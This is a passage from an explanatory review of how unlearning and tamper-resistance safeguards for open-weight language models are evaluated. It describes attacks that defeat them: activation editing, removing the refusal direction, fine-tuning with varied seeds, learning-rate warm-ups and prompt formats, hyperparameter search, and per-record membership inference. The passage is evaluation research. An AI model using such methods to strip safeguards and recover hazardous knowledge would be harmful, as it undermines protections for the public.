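| Adapted prompt | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Activation editing | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |

The attack in the second row is the logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer directly into scores for words and takes the highest-scoring answer letter. This tests whether an answer is present in earlier layers but suppressed in later ones. In the original Zephyr, the right answers become readable at layer 19. After RMU, they are nearly unreadable at every layer.

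In their pruning attack, Łucki and colleagues deleted weights that mattered for the hazardous text but not for general questions. They needed to delete only 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model.

Activation editing compares the original and altered models on hazardous questions and finds the direction at each layer in which their average activations differ. It then removes the component along that direction while the altered model runs. It changes no weights, and it adds only one direction per layer, which is far too little information to supply the answers.

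A tester who used only the logit lens would rank RMU safest, NPO second and DPO last. With activation editing, the order from safest to least safe is NPO, DPO, RMU. RMU comes last in all four rows below the logit lens, behind DPO, the ordinary safety training that unlearning is supposed to improve on.

The reversal follows from how RMU works. It adds a large, nearly constant distortion to the activations, so a method that reads them unedited picks up mostly distortion. Li and colleagues had also found near-chance readings with their probes and concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". But such readings would also occur if RMU had left the knowledge intact under the distortion. Editing can distinguish these explanations because it removes the distortion first. Editing the three layers that RMU had changed was enough, and editing only the last of them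 brought accuracy to 56.7%. The remainder $\epsilon$, which the derivation treats as small random error, apparently held much of what the model needed.

### A simpler edit, and an edit aimed at refusal

Activation editing had produced a different verdict a few months earlier. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a project of a few days reported in July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the same RMU model with the original Zephyr and extracted one "junk" direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. Removing both directions from all the activations recovered about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. Łucki and colleagues give the biology accuracy as 54.2%.

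From these figures, Arditi and Chughtai divided RMU's effect into two parts. The shallow part was noise that hid knowledge they could recover. They called the rest deep unlearning, because the knowledge stayed out of reach even after they had removed the noise. They suggested, plausibly, that RMU might redirect neurons that once helped with hazardous questions so that they no longer contribute usefully, but their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. The edited model also wrote fluently but sometimes gave wrong answers, as one would expect if it had lost part of the knowledge.

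Łucki and colleagues allowed a separate direction at each layer and got 64.7% on the same model, which leaves none of the gap on this benchmark to attribute to deep removal. The 29% of the biology gap that Arditi and Chughtai had failed to recover reflected the limits of their simpler edit. Asking for fluent written answers might still reveal some damage that a multiple-choice score misses, but the original argument for deep removal rested on that score. Arditi and Chughtai understood RMU well and had designed their attack for it, yet a better attack still closed the gap they had left.

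The same operation can fail if it removes the wrong direction. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, and removing it makes the model comply. A study posted on the LessWrong forum in 2026 tested whether unlearning works through the same mechanism. Its author looked for a refusal direction in six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different unlearning method. Only ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, gave a clean result. Removing the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its biology score didn't improve, and the statistics ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points.

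The test was inconclusive for the other five models. One already complied with most harmful requests, so there was no refusal to remove. In the ordinary RMU model, the edit only partly reduced refusals, and the other three models wrote text too broken to judge. An evaluator could have reported six failed attacks, even though five of them had not properly tested the model.

The author then repeated the Arditi and Chughtai edit on the same ILU-RMU model, this time removing directions linked to the unlearning, taken from the difference between the base model and the unlearned one. Accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9%, recovering 61% of the gap. The earlier edit, which removed a direction linked to refusal, had recovered nothing.

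These scores probably overstate what the models could explain. The author read a small sample of answers that had turned from wrong to right, and the reasoning supported the answer in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. But the reasoning supported only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been right all along, so much of the poor reasoning came from the unlearned models rather than the edit.

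### Access to the original model, other models and cybersecurity

An attacker who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. Assuming access to the original makes sense when testing what remains in the weights, but it overstates the practical threat. Łucki and colleagues therefore repeated the activation edit without the original, comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. On RMU the best result was 54.6%, a recovered share of 72%, compared with about 100% when the original was used. The edit also lowered the MMLU score by about three points. Most of the recovery therefore did not depend on having the original model.

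The adapted prompt attack also used the original model, whose activations were the target to match. Under the threat model, an attacker without the original could fine-tune the unlearned model until the protection fails and use the result instead. This is plausible for RMU, where a handful of examples is enough, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't need a prompt.

All the main results come from one model with seven billion weights, but some evidence suggests that RMU's weakness extends to other models. Łucki and colleagues altered questions to get past RMU on Zephyr, and the same questions raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, by up to 29%. The LessWrong results on Llama also support this.

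Enhanced GCG was an adaptive attack on the model its inventors fitted it to, but it becomes a fixed attack when others run the same code on other models, where it may not work as well. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the published code as one of its attacks. It draws fresh questions from WMDP for the search, but targets the same three layers that Łucki and colleagues chose for RMU on Zephyr. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies enhanced GCG, activation editing and fine-tuning to a new method for removing abusive language. These are better tests than ordinary GCG, but when an attack fails, evaluators still need to find out why, using the kind of diagnosis that exposed RMU.

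The cybersecurity results are much less informative than the biology ones. The original Zephyr scored only 42.6% on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so unlearning had less to remove. RMU lowered the score by 14.9 points and NPO by 9.9. Random variation in which questions were chosen is alone enough to give each score a margin of error of about two points either way, roughly a fifth of NPO's reduction. In biology, the corresponding share is less than a tenth.

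With that caution, RMU again looks weak. Activation editing brought its cybersecurity score back to 41.6%, a recovered share of 93%, and the adapted prompt brought it to 35.3%, a recovered share of 51%. The same edit broke the NPO model, whose MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Its cybersecurity score also fell, to 23.4%, so a tester who looked only at that score might have wrongly concluded that NPO had resisted the attack. Editing a single layer avoided this damage and brought the cybersecurity score to 35.0%.

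### Does NPO remove more, or did it face weaker attacks?

NPO held up better than RMU and DPO under every attack in the table except the logit lens. Łucki and colleagues write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" and suggest that gradient ascent, the older technique behind it, may be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but there are several reasons to doubt their explanation.

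The researchers tailored their attacks more closely to RMU than to NPO. Before designing any attacks, they studied at length RMU's trigger words, its response to a supplied answer and the spread of distortion from token to token. They made several changes to the prompt attack for RMU alone and invented the targeted disturbance of words for it. They describe no comparable investigation of NPO and no changes made only for it. NPO's recovered share of 47% under the adapted prompt came from a general-purpose version of that prompt.

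Activation editing also seems to have been a poor fit. It reduced the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so it was removing things the model needed. The version that didn't use the original model worked better, reaching 49.4% against 45.1% for the version that did. More access should not make an attacker worse off, so the attacker was probably not using it well. Using the 49.4% figure, NPO's recovered share rises from 45% to 57%.

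The results also depend on the format of the question. The table covers questions put to Zephyr as plain text, but Łucki and colleagues also ran the tests with the markers that a chat model normally sees around a user's message. With those markers, the adapted prompt recovered 62% of the loss from RMU and 55% from NPO, which narrowed the gap between the methods from 22 percentage points to about seven. The NPO and DPO models had an unusual advantage on this benchmark because Łucki and colleagues had trained both on multiple-choice questions much like those in the test, while RMU was trained on articles and other running text. Part of NPO's resistance may therefore be a learned reluctance to pick the right letter, which is little evidence that the model lost the underlying biology knowledge.

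General damage to the model may also help explain NPO's low recovered share. NPO lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU. If NPO made the model worse at answering questions of any kind, even an attack that uncovered all the hazardous knowledge would fall short of 64.4%.

Fine-tuning gives the strongest evidence that the knowledge was still there. Training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised NPO's accuracy to 52.7%, higher than any figure for it in the table. A thousand such examples fully restored all three models. The retain set contains general biology, and for NPO it took the form of multiple-choice questions, so the training may have taught the model some useful facts or only restored its ability to answer such questions. Łucki and colleagues do not report how the original Zephyr scored after the same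 training, which would have helped to separate these effects. Even so, a model is unlikely to learn much biology from ten questions. NPO fails by their own standard, which counts unlearning as failed if training on nearly unrelated data restores substantial accuracy.

Later work is mixed on whether NPO is harder to reverse. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a finding by Fan and colleagues that standard NPO leaves the model in a narrow valley of the training loss, where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning. In the LessWrong tests, activation editing recovered 64% of the lost biology score from an NPO model and 57% from an RMU model, the opposite order from Zephyr. That NPO model wrote incoherent text in response to any question, so its gain is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems instead recovered about 92% of the lost score for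 RMU and about 48% for NPO.

NPO may well be harder than RMU to reverse with a small amount of training, but the biology scores on Zephyr do not show that it removed the knowledge, which is a stronger claim. A fair comparison would require studying how NPO suppresses answers as closely as Łucki and colleagues studied RMU's distortion, then building an attack based on the findings.

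## How far does the outcome of a fine-tuning attack depend on its settings?

Łucki and colleagues overturned RMU's published result by designing new attacks. Two other safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, failed against attacks that their own developers had already run, when Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated those attacks with a different random seed or a slightly different training schedule. Rando and colleagues cite this result, published in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, when they call adaptive evaluation impractical. The study by Qi, Wei and colleagues shares three authors with the work by Łucki and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

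Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise (Representation Noising) in 2024. The method trains a chat model until harmful questions produce something close to random noise in its activations. They described this as removing harmful information, but they scored it by whether the model answered harmful questions, so their evidence is about refusal. They reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful questions and answers.

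TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers, is meant to remove knowledge, and its developers scored it on WMDP. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. They tested the models the two teams had released, mostly with the kinds of fine-tuning each team had said its method should withstand. They also checked with both teams that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

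### Repeating the same attack

A fine-tuning run depends partly on chance, mainly through the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes that order. The RepNoise code never shuffled the examples, so it gave the same result every time. The TAR code did shuffle them, but a software library that passed the data to the model could undo the shuffling or reset the seed, so TAR's developers may have unknowingly measured the same ordering repeatedly.

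Qi and colleagues fixed the shuffling and ran each attack five times. The RepNoise scores that Rosati and colleagues had published fell within the range of the new runs, so their result was real. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2 after the same attack.

The change for TAR was just as large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.1% on the WMDP biology questions before TAR and 28.1% after it. Three attacks were repeated over five seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them left the score near guessing and that the third raised it to about 45%, a recovered share of roughly 39%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, a recovered share of at least 74%.

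These attacks trained the model on the forget set, which is biology text, so part of the gain may be new learning. But new learning can't explain all of it. In some runs, the same training also restored the model's chemistry and cybersecurity scores, which had fallen along with the biology score, even though biology papers teach very little about computer security.

Seeds also matter when the model has no special defence to break. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They saved 150 checkpoints and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each one fulfilled, which tests trained refusal rather than removed knowledge. In the widest case, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds for the same model, data and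 training time. Some of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers, since repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave different scores.

A spread of nine points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar defences. It would not have changed the main finding of Fraser and colleagues, because fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more harmful whatever the seed. With TAR, an attack recovered either almost nothing or most of what the method had removed, depending on the seed.

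A little probability shows why a single run is such weak evidence. Let $p$ be the chance that one run of an attack breaks the safeguard. If the runs are independent, a tester who makes $k$ of them sees no success at all with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

If an attack succeeds on each run with probability $p = 0.3$, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who runs it five times still has a 17% chance of seeing only failures. Five failures in five runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an attack that works up to 45% of the time. An attacker who holds the weights can run the attack again, so Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the run that went worst for the defence.

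### Training code and the learning-rate schedule

Two implementations of an attack can produce different results even if a paper would describe them the same way. Rosati and colleagues' code for attacking RepNoise mistakenly trained the model to predict every token in each example, including the user's question and the padding that makes short examples as long as the others, instead of concentrating on the harmful answers. After Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training library and corrected this mistake, the attack consistently made the protected model as harmful as the unprotected one.

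About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, which could have helped either the defence or the attack. With new attack and test sets that did not overlap, the protected and unprotected models still ended up equally harmful.

For TAR, the standard library generally made the attacks more reliable. The RepNoise mistake is more troubling, because when a bug makes an attack fail, the defence looks strong. Developers who hope their method will hold have little reason to look for a bug when the attack fails.

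The learning-rate schedule determines how large the training steps are at each stage of a run. Qi and colleagues turned to it after plotting the training loss during two of the attacks that TAR often survived. The loss spiked sharply in the first few steps, where the gradients were enormous. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke before it could relearn anything, which would explain why the attacks failed.

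If so, an attacker only needs to raise the step size more slowly at the start. The researchers lengthened this warm-up period and then let the steps shrink again, as is common when training language models, and left everything else unchanged. The original schedule had given erratic results and sometimes failed, but the new one recovered most of the lost accuracy every time with essentially the same amount of computation.

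This attack changes only a schedule, but it is fully adaptive because the change came from working out how TAR resisted. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR's training to withstand more than the first few steps of an attack, but the released model's resistance seems to have depended heavily on disrupting the start.

### The wording of the test and the choice of training data

Sometimes a tester can raise a model's score without training it further. The first version of the TAR model scored 24.0% on the WMDP biology questions in their standard format, about what guessing would give. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format, let the model write a full answer, and had people or GPT-4o work out which option it had chosen.

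Even the standard scoring by answer letter was sensitive to small changes, including a change to the marker that normally marks the start of a text for the model and that users never see. The table gives the biology scores under this scoring.

| Model | Plain question | Chat format | Plain question with opening marker | Chat format with opening marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 | 71.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
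| TAR, first version | 24.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| TAR, second version | 28.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

Changing the format also shifts the original model's score considerably, so it is not a reliable test of what a model knows. But the first TAR model gained almost 16 points from a marker that contains no biology. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that biology material had been included by mistake in that model's retain set, and they released the second version to correct this.

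The second version stayed near 25% in every format, but it had also lost much of its ability on other tasks. It often answered harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, with gibberish, and it solved only 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. This damage was far worse than the loss of general knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues had acknowledged, and it makes the low biology score weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

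Fine-tuning produced clearer results. Qi and colleagues trained the second version only on its retain set, the material TAR was supposed to leave alone, and recovered most of the lost biology score. They also fine-tuned a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions.

If fine-tuning recovers information that the training data doesn't contain, that information was still in the model. It is easier to make sure the information is absent from 100 everyday instructions than from tens of thousands of documents. The RepNoise result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the method removes information. The TAR result is somewhat weaker evidence of the same kind.

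### An average over 28 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against more attacks than most developers try. Qi and colleagues count 28 behind its headline result, but 20 of them trained on the same biology text and differed only in settings such as step size, schedule and the number of examples per step. The other eight used three other datasets. Two of the 28 used LoRA, a common technique that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Both of those attacks succeeded, as Tamirisa and colleagues reported.

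The headline figure was the average over all the attacks, which obscures a result like this. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 65%, the average is about 28%. That looks like almost complete protection, although anyone who picks the right technique can recover nearly all the removed knowledge. Adding more weak attacks would lower the average further and make the protection look even stronger.

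Qi and colleagues call for evaluations to emphasise the worst case, and for claims to state which changes to the weights a defence is meant to withstand. A developer could honestly say that TAR makes some kinds of fine-tuning harder, but results in the original paper already contradict the claim of broad resistance.

### Searching for the right settings

If hand-picked settings are unreliable, a program can search for better ones. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a public toolkit for this in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 models with up to eight billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of their nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the other alters its internal representations while it runs. The program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack.

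These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a general knowledge test. Hossain and colleagues added this condition because the search would otherwise favour models that agree to everything but have become useless. Without it, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

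Every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack, which trains a model on harmful answers together with a jailbreak, produced the highest score for 14 models. A tester who had run only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven. The refusals of a TAR-trained model held up somewhat better, with a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. However, its knowledge score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

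Defences have settings too, and a defence may fail only because its settings are poor. Hossain and colleagues checked this on three models for two defences: Booster, which trains a model so that it learns less from a simulated harmful step, and a version of TAR. They first made a weakened attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data, and searched for its best settings on the undefended model. Then they searched for the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the best settings for both the weakened and full-strength attacks, this time against the tuned defences.

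Under the weakened attack, tuning Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The full-strength attack scored at least 0.82 against both defences on all three models, with or without tuning.

A developer who had tested Booster only on Qwen3-8B with the weakened attack could have published an impressive result with every number correct. Booster may be useful when a few harmful examples get into a customer's data by accident, but such a result gives no reason to expect it to protect against someone deliberately trying to remove the safeguard.

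The arithmetic for seeds also applies to settings. Suppose that one combination of settings in ten works against a defence, and that a run with a working combination succeeds half the time. Each random try then has a 5% chance of success. Twenty tries will all fail about 36% of the time, and 40 tries about 13% of the time. A program that learns from earlier tries should do better. Developers who choose settings by hand may do worse, because they tend to pick settings close to those they had in mind when designing the defence.

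Taking the best of 40 tries lets luck raise a multiple-choice score only slightly. If 40 models all guessed on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the best of them would score about 28%, far below the 60% that attackers reached with TAR. The best result is also the relevant one, because an attacker would keep it and discard the others.

Searching settings still differs from tailoring an attack, because the program only chooses among listed values for existing attacks. Each search also takes dozens of training runs. The program might well have found the gentler schedule that defeated TAR if the list had included it, but it would not have led anyone to move the added text to the front of the prompt, as Łucki and colleagues did for RMU.

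### Training for longer

The length of the attack is the easiest setting to change. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued an attack without changing its other settings. They applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion weights, then trained each defended model on three passes through a set of 9,000 harmful questions and answers. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

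Harmfulness increased in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to the final harmfulness. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 cases, but the smallest rise was only 0.022. The VAA defence kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, but it had already reduced the model's general ability, which was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as the model's general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have gained little from that final model and might have done better to stop earlier.

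Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of these defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. In most of their runs, however, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. This suggests that many of the defences gave little delay, and that extra training time was not the main reason they failed. Each run used a single seed, so small differences between defences mean little, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in every run.

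They also offer a reason to expect such failures. Each of the 15 defences they surveyed relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The developer has to settle on those assumptions before releasing the model, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated robustness claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which might certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful because a burglar has to leave before someone comes. A person training a downloaded model has no such deadline and only has to pay for computing, so a test that limits the number of training steps needs to explain why an attacker would stop there.

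Published tests have set very different limits on the length of fine-tuning attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the longest attack in each of ten earlier papers that tried to draw hazardous biology knowledge out of language models. These ranged from 8 steps to 3,000. Four of the papers stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and six at 500 or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps.

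The number of steps is only a rough guide to the strength of an attack, because a step may use one example or more than a hundred. The 3,000-step attack by Łucki and colleagues used one example per step. Tamirisa and colleagues are listed with 500 steps of up to 128 examples each, so their attacks may have shown the model about 20 times as much text. The list also conflicts with the claim of 5,000 steps that Qi and colleagues quote for TAR, so even for a well-known result it can be hard to establish how large the attack was.

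A short attack is enough for a paper that sets out to break a method, if it succeeds. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of what RMU had removed with only five examples, so they didn't need a longer attack. Short attacks are a problem when they fail and a developer presents the failure as evidence of durability. One of the ten papers proposes an unlearning method designed to resist relearning, yet its longest attack lasted 15 steps.

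### From refusal to removed knowledge

Much of this evidence is about models that were trained to refuse. Refusal is easier to undo than real removal would be, because the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer.

TAR gives a small example of how suppressing knowledge differs from refusing unsafe requests. Its second version was trained to suppress knowledge of biological weapons, but it fulfilled 32.2% of the unsafe requests in a general test of refusal, compared with 22.2% for the original Llama-3. That training had apparently made the model less likely to refuse.

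O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data without hazardous biology. The models' scores on biology tests stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, and fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise them at all. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data without toxic or harmful text. That filtering made it only slightly harder to fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that leaving out data protects against behaviour that depends on exact information, but not against behaviour that is mainly a style of response. The second model had only 1.7 billion weights, so the comparison is tentative.

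The scores from *TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* therefore do not measure how easily a model would regain removed knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues included an unlearning method, a variant of NPO originally built to remove the biology knowledge in WMDP, but retrained it to suppress harmful answers in general. Its failure at this does not show how the original version would do against an equally long attack meant to recover the biology knowledge.

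The lessons about testing carry over to unlearning much better, because they come from how fine-tuning works. An unlucky seed, a bug in the training code or a badly chosen schedule can spoil an attack regardless of what it is meant to recover. Qi and colleagues found that seeds, training code and the choice of data mattered for both RepNoise, which was scored on refusal, and TAR, which was scored on knowledge. They showed the effects of schedule and prompt format only for TAR, the case closer to unlearning.

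The advice to train for longer needs more care when the attack targets knowledge rather than refusal. More harmful examples simply strengthen an attack on refusal, but an attacker who keeps training on biology text will eventually teach the model new biology.

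## Do privacy tests have to be tuned for each record?

A person who asks a company to delete their data usually wants nobody to be able to tell that the company's model ever used it. This differs from removing biology knowledge. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with one illness, anyone who can tell that a patient's record was in the training data has learned the diagnosis, even if the model never reveals the record's contents. Testers check this kind of deletion with membership inference attacks, and a failed attack is as hard to interpret here as it was for RMU. But testers have to tailor these attacks further, because two records in the same forget set may need different tests.

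*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a game. A challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set and applies an unlearning method. The challenger then flips a fair coin to choose between a record from the forget set and a similar record that the model never saw. The attacker receives the chosen record and the unlearned model, and must work out which kind of record it is. The attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and can draw on similar data. Random guessing wins half the time, and no attacker could do better if unlearned models had exactly the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set.

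The model in this game has trained on the record and then unlearned it, so the record can leave a different trace from ordinary training data, such as abnormally low confidence. An attack taken unchanged from the privacy literature may test for the wrong trace.

### One attacker for all records, or one for each

Most tests of unlearning have used what Hayes and colleagues call a population attack, which applies the same rule to every record. For example, the attacker may collect the model's losses on some deleted and some unseen records, train a simple classifier to separate the two groups, and use it on the remaining records. But records differ in difficulty. A model may be very confident about a clear photograph it never trained on and unsure about a confusing one it did train on, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data.

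A per-record attack compares each record only with itself. Hayes and colleagues call theirs U-LiRA because it adapts LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2022. It works as follows for one record.

1. Train many comparison models on random samples of similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. Apply the unlearning method under test to the models that trained on the record, so that they unlearn it.
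3. Query every comparison model with the record, and turn the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct label into a score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near 0 and 1.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from the models that unlearned the record, with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and another to the scores from the models that never saw it, with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$.
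5. Take the score $s$ from the model under attack and compute

$$P(\text{unlearned} \mid s) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}.$$

If the result is above one half, the attacker guesses that the model was trained on the record and then unlearned it. Comparing likelihoods would be the best possible test if the attacker knew the true distributions of whole models. U-LiRA approximates that test using a single output and two fitted curves, so its success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

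Suppose a clear photograph has a mean score of 3 in models that never saw it and 5 in models that unlearned it, while a confusing photograph has means of −3 and −1. All four standard deviations are 1. The model under attack assigns the clear photograph's label a probability of 99%, a score of about 4.6, and the formula gives a 77% chance that the model once trained on it. The model assigns the confusing photograph's label a probability of only 20%, a score of about −1.4, but the formula again gives 77%, because a model that never saw this photograph would normally be much less confident.

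An attacker who uses a separate cut-off for each photograph, halfway between its two means, is right 84% of the time. With one cut-off for both photographs, the best possible accuracy is 67%, because any cut-off that separates the scores of one photograph leaves almost all the scores of the other on one side.

A second problem is that averaging can hide an exposed record, even when the attack is tuned for each one. When the two distributions have equal spread and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best attacker is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a forget set has 100 records. For 99 of them, $d = 0.2$ and the attacker is right 54.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing. For the last one, $d = 4$ and the attacker is right 97.7% of the time. The average is 54.4%. Reporting only this figure would make the deletion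 look nearly successful for everyone, including the one person whose membership an attacker can almost certainly detect.

### How much more leakage the per-record test found

Hayes and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on seven unlearning methods. They used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They trained 256 models, each on a random half of the pictures, and unlearned 40 different forget sets from each model, giving 10,240 unlearned models per method. Each forget set held 200 pictures from a single class. They used half of the unlearned models as comparison models and half as targets. For each of the 5,000 pictures in the class, the attacker had 128 comparison models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

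This design is already a shortcut. Hayes and colleagues needed only 256 training runs because every model served as a comparison for thousands of pictures at once. Following the five steps separately for each of 5,000 pictures, with 128 fresh pairs of models per picture, would take 1.28 million runs. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) calls this literal procedure computationally infeasible in most cases.

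SCRUB and SPARSITY did best. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original model's predictions on the forget set and to agree with them on the retain set. SPARSITY trains further on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After either method, the accuracy of the strongest population attack fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, which puts its accuracy below 65%. An earlier version of the paper by Hayes and colleagues reported U-LiRA's accuracy as above 70%, which does not fit these figures, and the later version omits that number.

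The two methods had removed more than four-fifths of the attacker's advantage as measured by the population attack, but as much as half of it may have remained as measured by U-LiRA. This gap appeared even though the population attack had some help, since it could be trained on labelled records from the same model it then attacked.

The two attacks did rank the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this result to justify using only low-compute membership tests. That is reasonable for a paper meant to show that an add-on improves an existing method, but it would not support a claim that the improved method protects anyone, because these tests may understate the leakage of every method they rank.

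SCRUB and SPARSITY made most of the deleted pictures harder to identify, but each of the seven methods made some of them easier to identify. Hayes and colleagues also followed one picture through 100 models that had unlearned it and that differed only in the order of the training data. The attacker's estimated probability averaged more than 90%, yet the attack still guessed wrong on ten of the models. A person whose record resembles that picture might be safe or exposed depending on how the developer happened to shuffle the data.

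People who never asked for deletion can also lose privacy. After unlearning with NegGrad+, which trains backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set, the attack worked better on nearly 70% of the retained pictures in the class. With SCRUB and SPARSITY, it worked better on more than half. Many of these methods train further on the retain set, which probably makes the model memorise it more closely. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a later benchmark many retained pictures became easier to identify even after the developer had properly retrained the model without a tenth of its data.

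Hayes and colleagues also tried a language model, Google's PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 general instructions and 300 planted examples: 100 random strings, 100 invented private details about people, and 100 false answers. They then unlearned one group at a time. They used far fewer comparison models this time, ten that had unlearned the group and ten that had never seen it. They report 2,400 models in total, but the procedure they describe produces about 160.

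U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private details and the false answers, while the population attack did much worse. For the random strings, U-LiRA became much weaker after the developer had kept training on the retain set for two passes, but by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before any unlearning. By then the model gave the deleted strings a much lower probability than a model that never saw them would, and this was just as easy to detect as the original memorisation. A method such as NPO, which pushes an answer's probability down without reference to a retrained model, could plausibly overshoot in the same way.

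Each record would therefore need its own stopping point. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the random strings. They stopped unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to the level typical of models that never saw it. Many strings' probabilities kept falling anyway, because unlearning the other strings affected them too. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

### What U-LiRA leaves to the tester

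*WARP* (2025), which proposes a defence for unlearned models, points out that U-LiRA is effectively an adaptive attack, because its comparison models go through the same unlearning method as the target, with the same settings. This tailoring takes computing time, but it is much easier than the tailoring that defeated RMU, because anyone who can run the unlearning method can build the comparison models without understanding how the method works.

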